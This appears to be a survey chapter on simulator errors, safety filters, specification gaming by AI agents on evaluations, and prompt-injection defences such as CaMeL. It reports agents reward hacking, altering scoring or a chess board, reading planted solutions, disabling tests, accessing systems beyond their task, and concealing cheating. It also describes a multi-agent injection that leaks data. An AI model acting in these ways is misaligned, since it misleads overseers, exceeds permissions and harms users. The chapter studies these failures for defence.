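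If the reward rises during training while corrections become rarer and smaller, the agent is learning to respect the limit. If the corrections don't decline as the reward rises, it may be learning to use the filter. A masked agent never needs corrections, but designers can record how much probability its policy gave to forbidden actions before the mask removed them.

Designers can check what they infer from the logs by switching off the filter in a simulator. In the drone experiment, this test showed differences between agents that had looked almost equally good with the filter on.

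## What happens when the simulator or model is wrong near a limit?

Safety filters and training simulators both rely on a model of how the agent's surroundings respond to its actions. Because training tends to bring agents right up to their limits, even a small error in the model can cause a failure.

### The cart with weak brakes or a late check

Suppose the cart rolls toward the wall at 2 meters per second, and its designers believe the brakes can slow it by 2 meters per second every second. By the stopping rule, it needs 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 meter to stop. A policy trained to arrive quickly will start braking exactly 1 meter from the wall.

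If the brakes can really slow the cart by only 1.8 meters per second every second, it needs 1.11 meters. It hits the wall at

√(v² − 2a′d) = √(4 − 2 × 1.8 × 1) ≈ 0.63 meters per second,

where a′ is the real braking rate and d is the distance at which braking starts. A policy that keeps 0.2 meters of slack starts braking at 1.2 meters and stops 9 centimeters short of the wall.

A late check can do even more harm. Suppose the brakes are perfect, but the filter checks the cart every 0.1 seconds and its rule doesn't account for the time between checks. The cart passes a check 1 meter from the wall, coasts for 0.1 seconds and starts braking with only 0.8 meters left. It hits the wall at about 0.89 meters per second. With both errors, it hits at about 1.06 meters per second.

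For a cart that brakes with no slack, the impact speed is v√(1 − a′/a), where a is the braking rate the designers assumed. Brakes that are 10% too weak therefore leave the cart with 32% of its speed, and brakes that are 1% too weak leave it with 10%. (The energy of the impact grows with the square of the speed, so it is simply proportional to the error.)

Now suppose a careless driver starts braking at a random point between 1 and 3 meters from the wall. With the weak brakes, the driver hits the wall only when braking starts in the last 11 centimeters of that 2-meter range, which happens in about 6% of runs. The trained policy always starts braking at 1 meter, so it hits the wall in every run.

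### Why training finds a simulator's errors

A simulator underrates some policies and overrates others, and training favors the overrated ones. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good, and the simulator's score for each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The policy with the highest score will be overrated by about 3.2 points on average. A learner isn't limited to a fixed list of policies and can keep adjusting its policy toward whatever the simulator overrates.

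Singh (2026) measured this effect in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*. The simulator was a neural network that predicts the next state of the four-legged robot ANYmal D from its recent states and commands. Singh trained walking policies in several versions of it, then ran the policies in a conventional physics simulator that stood in for the real robot.

In a pilot test, policies from three simulators that Singh had rebuilt earned 3.79 to 5.13 points in training, while a policy from the simulator the original developers had released earned 2.07. In the physics simulator, the three high scorers fell in every episode and the low scorer fell in 10%. The policies that fell every time had moved into situations 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those the developers' own policy encountered. The recorded data contained no falls, so the rebuilt simulators almost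 never predicted one.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning (2026)* illustrates the same problem with an agent that must cross a room through a small gap in a wall, where a strong wind blows. An agent that moves at random rarely reaches the gap, so a simulator fitted to its data predicts the wind there badly, even though every successful policy must pass through the gap. The paper proposes training a second component, a critic, to find such errors.

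Better average accuracy may not solve the problem. Singh trained another simulator on 6 million steps of data from the physics simulator. It predicted the robot's motion more accurately than the released version at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. But when Singh ran the developers' policy inside it, the policy fell in 39% of episodes, although it almost never fell in the physics simulator. Singh also further trained 18 copies of the released version on the new data. All 18 improved at short-range prediction, but 13 produced policies that mostly failed to walk.

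Running the developers' policy inside each copy better predicted which copies would produce walking policies. This test requires a policy that designers already trust, and it may mainly measure how much each copy differs from the original. The study covers one robot and one gait, with no tests on hardware.

### Errors that learners have exploited

Many of the clearest cases come from digital evolution, in which a program repeatedly copies and varies the highest-scoring designs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts from the researchers involved.

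In one, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to swim. Some learned to twitch small body parts very quickly, which propelled them at unrealistic speeds. His simulator used Euler's method, which assumes that velocities and forces stay constant during each time step. For a weight on a spring with no friction, this method multiplies the energy at every step by

1 + (ωh)²,

where h is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of 1 millisecond, a weight that swings once per second gains about 4% in energy every second. One that swings ten times per second gains about 50-fold. Fast movements therefore produce far more free energy than slow ones, and a search that rewards speed will favor them.

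Overlapping bodies are another source of free energy. When a simulator finds one solid object inside another, it pushes them apart, and the push can add energy. Sims's jumping creatures evolved to strike two corners of their bodies together, which threw them into the air. In a later project by Cheney and colleagues, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells, which sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed them back out, and they vibrated across the floor.

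In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how hard a simulator's contact errors can push objects in current robot benchmarks. When a robot placed a can in a basket, the physics engine PhysX sometimes computed an overlap of about 21.5 millimeters between the can and the basket's thin wall, although the two weren't touching. It then removed the whole overlap in one 4-millisecond step, which requires a speed of about 5.4 meters per second. In one episode, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 meters per second.

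The simulator error ejected objects that the policies had placed successfully, so those placements counted as failures. On five container tasks, 40 of one model's 44 failures involved such an ejection. These policies weren't exploiting the error, but an agent rewarded for throwing objects far could learn to trigger it.

Fast objects can also pass through thin walls if a simulator checks for contact only at each time step. A ball 1 centimeter wide moving at 10 meters per second travels 4 centimeters in a 4-millisecond time step. It can be in front of a 1-centimeter wall at one step and behind it at the next, so the simulator never detects a collision. If getting past the wall earns reward, training will favor speeds and angles that let the ball pass through.

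Learners have also gotten past walls by exploiting errors in how simulators handle contact. Lehman and colleagues report that characters in the video game NERO evolved a wiggle that let them walk up walls. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in a simulated game of hide-and-seek that pushed ramps through a wall, out of their opponents' reach.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports that seekers in that hide-and-seek game also learned to "surf" on boxes. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box moved with the agent that held it. After about 380 million episodes, seekers had learned to climb onto a box, hold it and ride it to the hiders' shelter. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote that agents quite often exploit an environment or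 its physics engine in unintended ways.

An arithmetic error can make the worst outcome look like the best. Robert Feldt evolved controllers to stop a landing aircraft with a cable while keeping the forces on the aircraft low. Lehman and colleagues explain that some controllers produced forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator then gave a perfect score to a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft.

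According to *Physical AI*, the errors a learner can find depend on the simulator's time step, the shapes used to detect collisions, the precision of the contact calculations and the softness of contacts. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption, which an agent can exploit in the real world as well as in a simulator. Their example is a traffic system whose designers wrongly assume that the routing software has no security flaws.

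### Filters built from samples

Designers can also use a simulator to build a safety filter. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) does this for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes. In its main example, an agent decides every 0.1 seconds whether to hit a bouncing ball and must never let it come to rest.

They divide all combinations of height and velocity into small squares. For each square and action, they simulate the next 0.1 seconds from evenly spaced starting points, such as 16 per square, and record which squares the ball ends up in. If a bounce involves chance, they can use the worst case.

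They then mark every square that contains a forbidden state as unsafe. If every action in a square can lead to an unsafe square, they mark that square as unsafe too, and repeat this step until no more squares change. In each remaining square, the filter permits only the actions whose recorded destinations are all safe.

If the recorded destinations were complete, the agent could never leave the safe squares. But samples can miss a destination, so the filter may permit an unsafe action. To check for this, the researchers ran an agent that acted at random under the filter for a million episodes. With squares of side 0.02, they found an unsafe run when they used 4 starting points per square, but none when they used 16 or more.

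Another filter was built with JuliaReach, a tool that computes a set guaranteed to contain every possible destination. This filter is safe by construction, but it took 41 hours to build, compared with 19 minutes for a sampled filter with squares of the same size. The two filters permitted largely the same actions.

The sampled filter has not been proved to cover every possible transition. The researchers found that 3 starting points per dimension captured more than 99% of the transitions from randomly chosen states, but the missing ones could lie near the limit, where a trained agent spends much of its time. They tested with a random agent because a trained one may act safely on its own and rarely challenge the filter, but random actions can miss gaps that a learner would find.

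The safety definition also covers only the moments when the agent makes a decision. If a cart moves at 2 meters per second and decides every 0.1 seconds, a filter using this definition could miss a post 10 centimeters thick, because the cart travels 20 centimeters between decisions. Even a complete set of destinations describes only the simulated system.

Finer squares reduce errors but require more memory. Halving their sides quadruples the number needed for the ball, and the number grows faster for systems with more variables. Brorholt (2022), in *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, found that coarse squares could make the method so conservative that it permitted no action even at the start. A later tool, *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), builds filters for hybrid systems automatically and stores them more compactly.

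### What a clean test record shows

If a policy fails with probability p in each run, independently of the others, the probability of seeing no failures in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

The probability of seeing no failures in n runs falls to 5% when np is about 3, where p is the failure rate per run. After n runs without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This bound is 0.1% for 3,000 runs and about 3 in a million for the million episodes in the ball experiment.

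The bound applies only to the tested policy under the test conditions. Further training changes the policy, and a reward for saving time may move it closer to the limit, so the earlier runs no longer bound its failure rate. Designers need another 3,000 runs to get the same assurance for the new policy.

Choosing among tested policies also weakens the bound. Suppose 20 policies each fail in 0.1% of runs, and testers run each one 3,000 times. On average, one policy will have a clean record by luck. If the designers deploy that policy, they will wrongly believe it is safer than the others.

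The runs must also be independent. Singh found that 3,200 overlapping stretches of robot data in one analysis came from only 4 independent stretches. If these had been crash tests without a crash, treating all 3,200 as independent would have given an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate, but 4 independent runs can rule out only failure rates above 53%.

A bound from simulated runs does not account for errors in the simulator. If the simulated brakes slow the cart by 2 meters per second every second, a policy that brakes at exactly 1 meter will pass any number of tests. If the real brakes slow it by only 1.8, the same policy will crash every time.

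### Margins for model error and late checks

A robust margin makes a limit stricter by at least as much as the model could be wrong. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, show how to add this margin to a filter that searches for a safe backup plan at every step. If the model is perfect, the system follows the plan exactly, so the plan only has to stay within the original limits. If the model is uncertain, the filter surrounds the plan with a tube that contains the real path with a chosen probability. The tube widens with time, so the filter tightens the limits more for later steps.

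Goodall and Belardinelli use a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty. Their filter checks whether a backup controller could bring the system to safety within a set number of steps. Allowing more steps lets the filter permit more actions but makes each check slower. Checking by repeated simulation would multiply the work by the number of samples, and they note that this becomes impractical when designers require a very low risk.

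Such margins are only as good as the uncertainty estimate. In the simulator that Singh audited, the estimate identified the least reliable predictions well but was far too small. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate.

The less certain the designers are about the cart's brakes, the more time a safety margin adds. In the earlier example, where the cart travels 16 meters from a standstill to a dock, the fastest safe time was 5.66 seconds. If the designers plan for braking of 1.8 m/s² instead of 2, the run takes 5.81 seconds, about 3% longer. If they can guarantee only 1 m/s², it takes 6.93 seconds, or 22% longer. Training will again bring the cart to the edge of the stricter limit, so the margin has to be at least as large as the actual error.

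The safety margin must also cover the time between checks. If a cart moving at 2 meters per second is checked every 0.1 seconds, it needs an extra 0.2 meters of stopping room if it could coast between checks, or 0.42 meters if it could accelerate at 2 meters per second squared. Checking every 0.01 seconds reduces the 0.42 meters to 0.04 but requires ten times as many checks.

Designers can prevent sudden pushes between overlapping objects by limiting how fast the simulator separates them. Zhou and colleagues placed a can in 300 positions in a basket. PhysX threw it out in 91% of them with the benchmark's settings, and in none with a limit of 0.1 meters per second. But a limit that stays on can change contacts that the task needs. On one task, a model succeeded in 87.5% of ordinary episodes and in only 50% of new episodes with such a limit. Correcting the faulty collision threshold worked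 better, raising the model's successes from 89 to 98 out of 100 episodes.

Designers of learned simulators sometimes reduce the reward where the simulator is uncertain, but this can create a new incentive. In one of Singh's simulators, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each episode after a single step.

### Randomized simulators and second simulators

Designers can vary a simulator's physics from one episode to the next, so that a policy has to work under many conditions. If the cart trains with brakes whose strength ranges from 1.8 to 2.2, braking at 1 meter will cause a crash in about half of the episodes, and the policy can learn to brake earlier.

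Randomization doesn't guarantee safety in every condition it includes, because the learner usually maximizes its average score. Suppose the brakes are weak in one episode out of 1,000, a crash loses 10 points, and braking early enough to prevent it loses 0.02 points in every episode. Preventing the rare crash saves only 0.01 points per episode on average, so the policy with the highest average score brakes later and crashes when the brakes are weak.

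*Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning (2026)* divides the gap between simulated and real performance into two parts. One comes from training on a limited number of simulated conditions, and the other from differences between the simulated range of conditions and the real one. More simulation reduces only the first part.

Randomization also can't remove an error that every version of the simulator shares. Baker and colleagues varied the rooms, objects and team sizes, but every version kept the rule that made box surfing possible.

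Making a simulator realistic can also cause problems. *Too Much of a Good Thing (2026)*, a position paper on humanoid robots, argues that real-world constraints can keep a policy from exploring well during training. It adds that engineers who have tuned a robot model to one simulator may find it expensive to switch to another.

Testing a policy in a second simulator can reveal whether it depends on the first one's errors. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to move more smoothly. Their method reduced joint acceleration by 26% to 32% compared with three other methods in the simulator MuJoCo, but the improvement did not carry over to a second simulator. Even within MuJoCo, altering only the time step changed the measured acceleration by a factor of nearly five. A limit or penalty on acceleration that suits one time step may therefore be far too loose or too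 strict at another.

A drop in performance when a policy moves to another simulator doesn't show which simulator is wrong. *UniLab (2026)* describes a two-way test in which researchers train a policy in each of two simulators and run both policies in both. They keep each policy's reward formula the same in both simulators, so a change in its score comes from the simulator.

Policies that fail in a second simulator may need only a small repair. In *SimEX (2026)*, a coding agent built robot skills in one simulator, and researchers tested them in another that stood in for the real robot. The skills almost never succeeded at first, but improved sharply after one trial and one repair.

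Two simulators can still share an error, for example if engineers take the cart's braking rate for both from the same data sheet. A braking test on the real floor would reveal the error.

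## How do software agents use permitted tools for unintended purposes?

A software agent can produce an unintended result even when all its tools work correctly. A tool allowlist specifies which tools the agent may use, but its designers care mainly about what the agent uses them for. The difference hardly matters for a tool that only looks up the weather, but a command shell lets an agent read and change files, run programs and contact other computers.

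The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. CAISI's *Background*, part of its research on cheating in these tests, explains that an agent that can run code has many new ways to find unintended solutions. Internet access has a similar effect. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that agents used the internet mostly to install software and sometimes to consult documentation, which CAISI considered legitimate, but some also searched it for the answers. An allowlist that includes internet access permits all of these uses.

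### Three kinds of misuse

An agent can use one tool for a purpose its designers didn't intend. Cybench, for example, is a set of hacking puzzles in which an agent has to break into a practice system or examine its files to find a secret string, called a flag. The puzzles come from past competitions, and many have published solutions. When CAISI searched its test logs, it found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a puzzle by finding the flag or a walkthrough online, and one in which the older model o3 had. (Coding agents also look up published fixes for the bugs they have to repair.)

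An agent can also combine permitted calls to produce a result that its designers wanted to prevent. Designers can't easily review every combination, because the number grows quickly with the length of the sequence. Ten tools allow 100 ordered pairs of calls and 100,000 sequences of five, even before counting the different inputs each tool accepts.

Finally, an agent can use a tool to tamper with whatever measures its success instead of doing the task. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), a study from the AI safety group Palisade Research, describes an early example. The researchers told language models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them a command shell to play through. Some models used the shell to alter the stored board position instead of outplaying the engine.

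*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a more elaborate case. METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The model's program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed. It also disabled a step the software needed to measure running time, so the program seemed to finish almost instantly.

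### Changing a ticket that can't be changed

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, from November 2025, contains a clear example of combining permitted calls. The company tested its model on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers while following a written policy. In one scenario, a distressed airline customer wants to move his flights by two days, but he has a basic economy ticket, which the policy doesn't allow the agent to change. The benchmark's designers expected the agent to refuse.

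But the policy let all passengers change cabin, including those in basic economy, and let passengers in other cabins change their flights. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that it could therefore upgrade the customer first and then change his flights. The policy permitted both steps because the customer no longer had a basic economy ticket when the agent changed his flights. Designers could prevent this by making the rule depend on the ticket the customer originally bought.

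The benchmark counted the solution as a failure. Anthropic called it legitimate, creative problem solving, but added that in other contexts, cleverly getting around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking, also known as specification gaming.

Whether this was gaming or good service depends first on the agent's objective. The agent did not game the benchmark's score, since its solution lowered it. If its objective was to satisfy the customer without breaking the written policy, it succeeded, but it may still have defeated the policy's purpose.

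Suppose a basic economy ticket costs $150 and a regular one $200. If the airline forbids changes to basic economy tickets so that it can charge more for flexibility, a customer who pays $50 to upgrade has bought that flexibility at the normal price. The airline loses nothing, and a helpful employee might suggest the upgrade. But if the customer can go back to basic economy afterward and get his $50 refunded, he gets the flexibility for free and the ban has no effect. If the airline has some other reason to keep these passengers on their original flights, even the paid upgrade defeats that purpose.

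Anthropic's system card, a report on the model's testing, mentions the later downgrade as an optional last step. According to the card's account of the case, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, nobody had instructed the model to look for loopholes, and the behavior appeared in several versions during its development. It disappeared when Anthropic changed the policy to say that the airline wanted to prevent any path to a modification, not just a direct one. The model evidently could follow the rule's purpose when the policy stated it. Because the original policy did not state that purpose, it is hard to blame the model for choosing the reading that helped the customer.

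A practical test is whether the person who wrote the rule would allow the whole sequence of steps after seeing it. An agent can't always know the answer, but it can describe the planned upgrade to the airline beforehand, so that the airline can accept the solution or close the loophole. Concealing the steps denies the airline that choice and makes the case for calling the behavior gaming much stronger.

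The same action can also be good practice in one setting and gaming in another. Looking up a known solution is often sensible at work, but it defeats the purpose of Cybench, where the evaluators want to know whether a model can find the solution by itself. CAISI acknowledges that it had not told the models this. In another test, CAISI had banned looking up any further details about a software vulnerability, although it thought an agent could reasonably download the vulnerable software and study it, as human researchers do.

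CAISI then rewrote its rules to separate these purposes. Agents in the second test may now download and inspect the software but may not look up analyses of the vulnerability or ready-made attacks. They must also use the specified vulnerability to produce the required effect, such as making a server unresponsive. Some models had instead overwhelmed the server with data, which satisfied the automatic scoring. CAISI now warns agents in the instructions that this will count as a failure.

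### What agents could do

Published measurements of how often agents use tools to game their tasks range from 0.1% of runs to more than half, largely because researchers measure different things. Some look for exploits that an agent could use, some tell agents to look for exploits, and others count how often agents game tasks under ordinary instructions.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, looked for exploits in ten popular agent benchmarks. They built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to find ways of scoring highly without doing the tasks. The exploits could use only information and actions available to an agent in a normal test.

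BenchJack found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. Two weaknesses were especially important. In some benchmarks, the agent and the scoring software shared a computing environment, so the agent could interfere with the scoring. In others, the scoring software accepted results that the agent could alter. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw of the second kind could be enough for a perfect score. These results show how much the permitted tools allow agents to do, but they do not show how often agents exploit such flaws.

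Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, had agents attempt the tasks but told them to look for ways to pass the tests without solving the task as intended. They started with 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks and ran more than 40,000 trials. After further trials and checks, they confirmed that 331 tasks, or about 18%, were open to gaming. (*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) puts the number at 323.)

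The final dataset contains 3,632 successful exploits by three models. About 62% involved programs that passed the tests without implementing any real logic. In 849 exploits, the agent followed the literal wording of a constraint but not its intent, and in 428 it replaced or modified software the system relied on. An exploit could belong to several categories.

Even when instructed to look for exploits, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 42% of its second-stage runs, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures don't estimate how often agents game tasks on their own, because the researchers encouraged gaming and kept only tasks where it had worked.

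### How often agents do it unprompted

CAISI found some of the lowest rates of cheating when it searched its logs. An AI system flagged suspicious runs, and people checked every successful case. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that cheating produced a successful solution in at least 0.3% of Cybench logs and 4.8% of logs from the vulnerability test. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. For example, all 14 models in one analysis tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench puzzle, and none guessed correctly.

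The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted attempts as well as successes, and its rates are higher. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) examines five models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit limits on what the agent may attack. A monitoring model checked each run for actions that were prohibited or outside the task's scope. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These are probably underestimates, because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

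In one AISI test, a setup mistake made the task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This attempt set off a security alert. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, avoided the need for a monitoring model by planting a temptation. They took 89 terminal tasks and added a folder that contained each task's solution and the tests that would score it. Software recorded every access to these files. The researchers ran five agents on every task with no warning and with four warnings of increasing detail. The table shows the percentage of completed runs in which the agent accessed the files:

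| Agent | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid using an information leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

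The first column probably overstates gaming. The researchers meant a note in the folder as a signal to stay out, but it only explained what the files were for. An agent that had no warning and looked through them hadn't clearly broken a rule. The second column is closer to ordinary use, because designers can tell an agent not to game a task but rarely know which exploit it will find. The software could detect only the planted exploits, though, so agents may have gamed some tasks in other ways.

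An agent's gaming rate on one benchmark is also a poor predictor of its rate on another. Roth and colleagues tested four of the agents on two other benchmarks. Each gamed at least 78% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, and at most 2% on EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four on the planted folder and the lowest on ImpossibleBench.

Models also game specifications outside coding tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes tests in eight settings, five of which didn't involve coding. In one, an agent recording sales on the last day of the quarter could meet its quota only by using its recording tool for invalid sales, such as a colleague's. In another, a customer service agent had to send every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers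 measured whether it left out the link more often with angry customers. Every model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude models least often.

Evidence from real work is scarcer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines 8,600 transcripts of people using coding agents. It describes some agents that added code to a project's main version without authorization and others that disabled tests after reasoning that they shouldn't.

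### What raises the rate

Agents seem to game hard tasks more often. Roth and colleagues found that agents accessed the planted files more often on tasks that took them longer to solve legitimately. Half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of a run, so agents often didn't wait for an honest attempt to fail.

METR found a similar pattern in 2025. On HCAST, a collection of software tasks, o3 gamed 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of difficult AI research tasks, gaming was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of about 30%, and on one task o3 did it in every run. Difficulty may not be the only reason for the gap, because on RE-Bench the model could read the entire scoring program. This made the program easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea.

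Some figures exaggerate how much task difficulty increases cheating. In METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents from several leading companies had cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. But this is a share of successes, and honest successes become rarer as tasks get harder. Suppose an agent succeeds by cheating in 2% of runs on both easy and hard tasks. If it also succeeds honestly in 80% of runs on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones, cheating accounts for 2.4% of its successes on easy tasks and 17% on hard ones, although it cheats equally often on both.

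Training can also make models game specifications more often. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the trained version gamed the specification more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which may reflect how much of the training used coding tasks.

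One explanation is that training rewarded shortcuts and the models learned to look for more of them. Anthropic has said that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code to fit particular tests at least partly because training had rewarded this. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't inspect how the leading companies trained their models, so they can't separate this effect from the effect of reasoning in general. Some of the earlier models were too weak to make progress on complicated tasks, so they had no chance to game them.

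Letting a trained model reason more had a smaller effect. All six models with adjustable reasoning gamed more often at the high setting than at the low one, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's general capability and how often it tried to cheat.

Insistent instructions to succeed could push an agent toward shortcuts, but there is little direct evidence that they do. In the sales setting, the agent was under pressure to meet a quota, but the researchers didn't compare this with a version without a quota. In Palisade's study, some models tampered with the chess game only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. Because this also implied that there was another way to win, the study doesn't isolate the effect of pressure.

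Researchers have tested instructions against gaming more thoroughly. In METR's experiment, telling o3 not to cheat on one RE-Bench task made almost no difference. Even when the instructions presented the task as research with real-world consequences, o3 gamed it in 14 of 20 attempts. A general warning worked better on four of the five newer agents in Roth and colleagues' study, cutting their gaming rates by roughly half. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose, but this could be due to chance, since each condition had fewer than 90 runs.

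Letting agents skip tasks they can't do can also help. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told agents to skip any data-entry task they couldn't do, the share that invented an answer for a missing document fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for the other models. The same approach worked less well when an agent had to write code for a problem with a faulty test.

### What the evidence shows about intent

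Test results show what an agent did, but not whether it understood that nobody wanted it to do that. After o3 had planned the exploit with the graphics program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 consistently answered that its exploit was acceptable. The model generated all these answers afterward, so they may not describe what led to the exploits.

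When AISI asked newer models about their attempts to cheat, the models didn't always acknowledge them, and described them as wrong less than half the time. AISI suggests that some of the models may have misunderstood the rules, and it doesn't use "cheating" to imply an intention to deceive.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal cheating, because the model may write none or leave out the prohibited action. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of cheating cases, because it decides for itself how much to write. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning contained no sign of the prohibited action. When a model does discuss the rule, its reasoning can show how it interpreted that rule. In Roth and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.2 had instructions not to read the planted folder. It ran the solution file anyway, then reasoned that the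 instruction prohibited reading the files but not running them.

In a run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 used the planted tests to match the required behavior exactly, but it told the user so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The automatic count does not distinguish this run from one in which an agent copies the solution and says nothing.

Some cases are ambiguous. METR found that o3 often tried to read programming contest answers that weren't available to it. METR counted these attempts as gaming because training might have instilled the habit, but said it isn't clear whether looking for nonexistent answers is cheating. METR also notes that models receive no reward during its evaluations. If training caused the behavior, the model is repeating what once raised its reward, which doesn't require a plan to deceive the evaluators.

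People rarely gamed METR's tasks this way, even though a higher score earned them more money. METR knows of only one case. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and occasionally used them.

Designers often don't need to know whether an agent intended to misuse a tool. CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it violates what the evaluator wanted to measure, regardless of what the model understood, because any such solution makes the result misleading. Intent matters more when designers choose a remedy. If an agent misunderstood a rule, clarifying it may be enough, as it was with the airline ticket, but rewording is less likely to help if the agent understood the rule and went ahead anyway.

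## What do provable limits on tools and code leave open?

Two kinds of design give stronger guarantees than a tool allowlist. One tracks where data came from and checks it before it reaches a tool. The other requires a machine-checked proof that a program has a stated property. However, an agent can meet the requirements of either without doing what its user wanted.

### Separating the plan from the data

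Data tracking is a defense against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Developers can train a model to ignore such instructions, but *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that defenses based on the model's learned behavior provide no hard guarantee.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, enforces its limits outside the model. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate its design with an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting:

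1. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request but not the chat messages. It writes a plan as a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. A "quarantined" language model, which has no access to tools, reads the chat messages and returns the address.
4. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with who may read it. These tags are called capabilities.
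5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security rule that examines the tool, its inputs and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

The privileged model writes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data, so no instruction hidden in that data can add a tool call to the plan, however persuasive it is. The data can only affect which of the plan's existing branches the program takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity.

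An attacker can still change the data. If a message in the channel gives a false address for Bob, the agent will follow its plan exactly and write to the wrong person. Designers can add a rule that recipients must come from a trusted source, but this would also reject Bob's real address, which came from the same channel.

CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, with comparable task performance, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Peters-Gill and colleagues tried a different attack, which tricks a database agent into reading private records. It failed in all five trials with CaMeL, and the agent still answered every ordinary query correctly. However, five trials rule out only success rates above about 45%.

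### Several protected agents

A system of protected agents may not be protected as a whole. Peters-Gill and colleagues built one from three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that could send Slack messages and emails. They asked it to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants, and hid an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

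The orchestrator and the database agent followed their original plans. But the orchestrator included the summary in its written request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions. The notification agent's privileged model therefore read the hidden instruction and added the email to its plan, and the data leaked even though each agent had kept its own guarantee.

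The researchers prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any such hierarchy of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity as a whole if one of its tools returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels.

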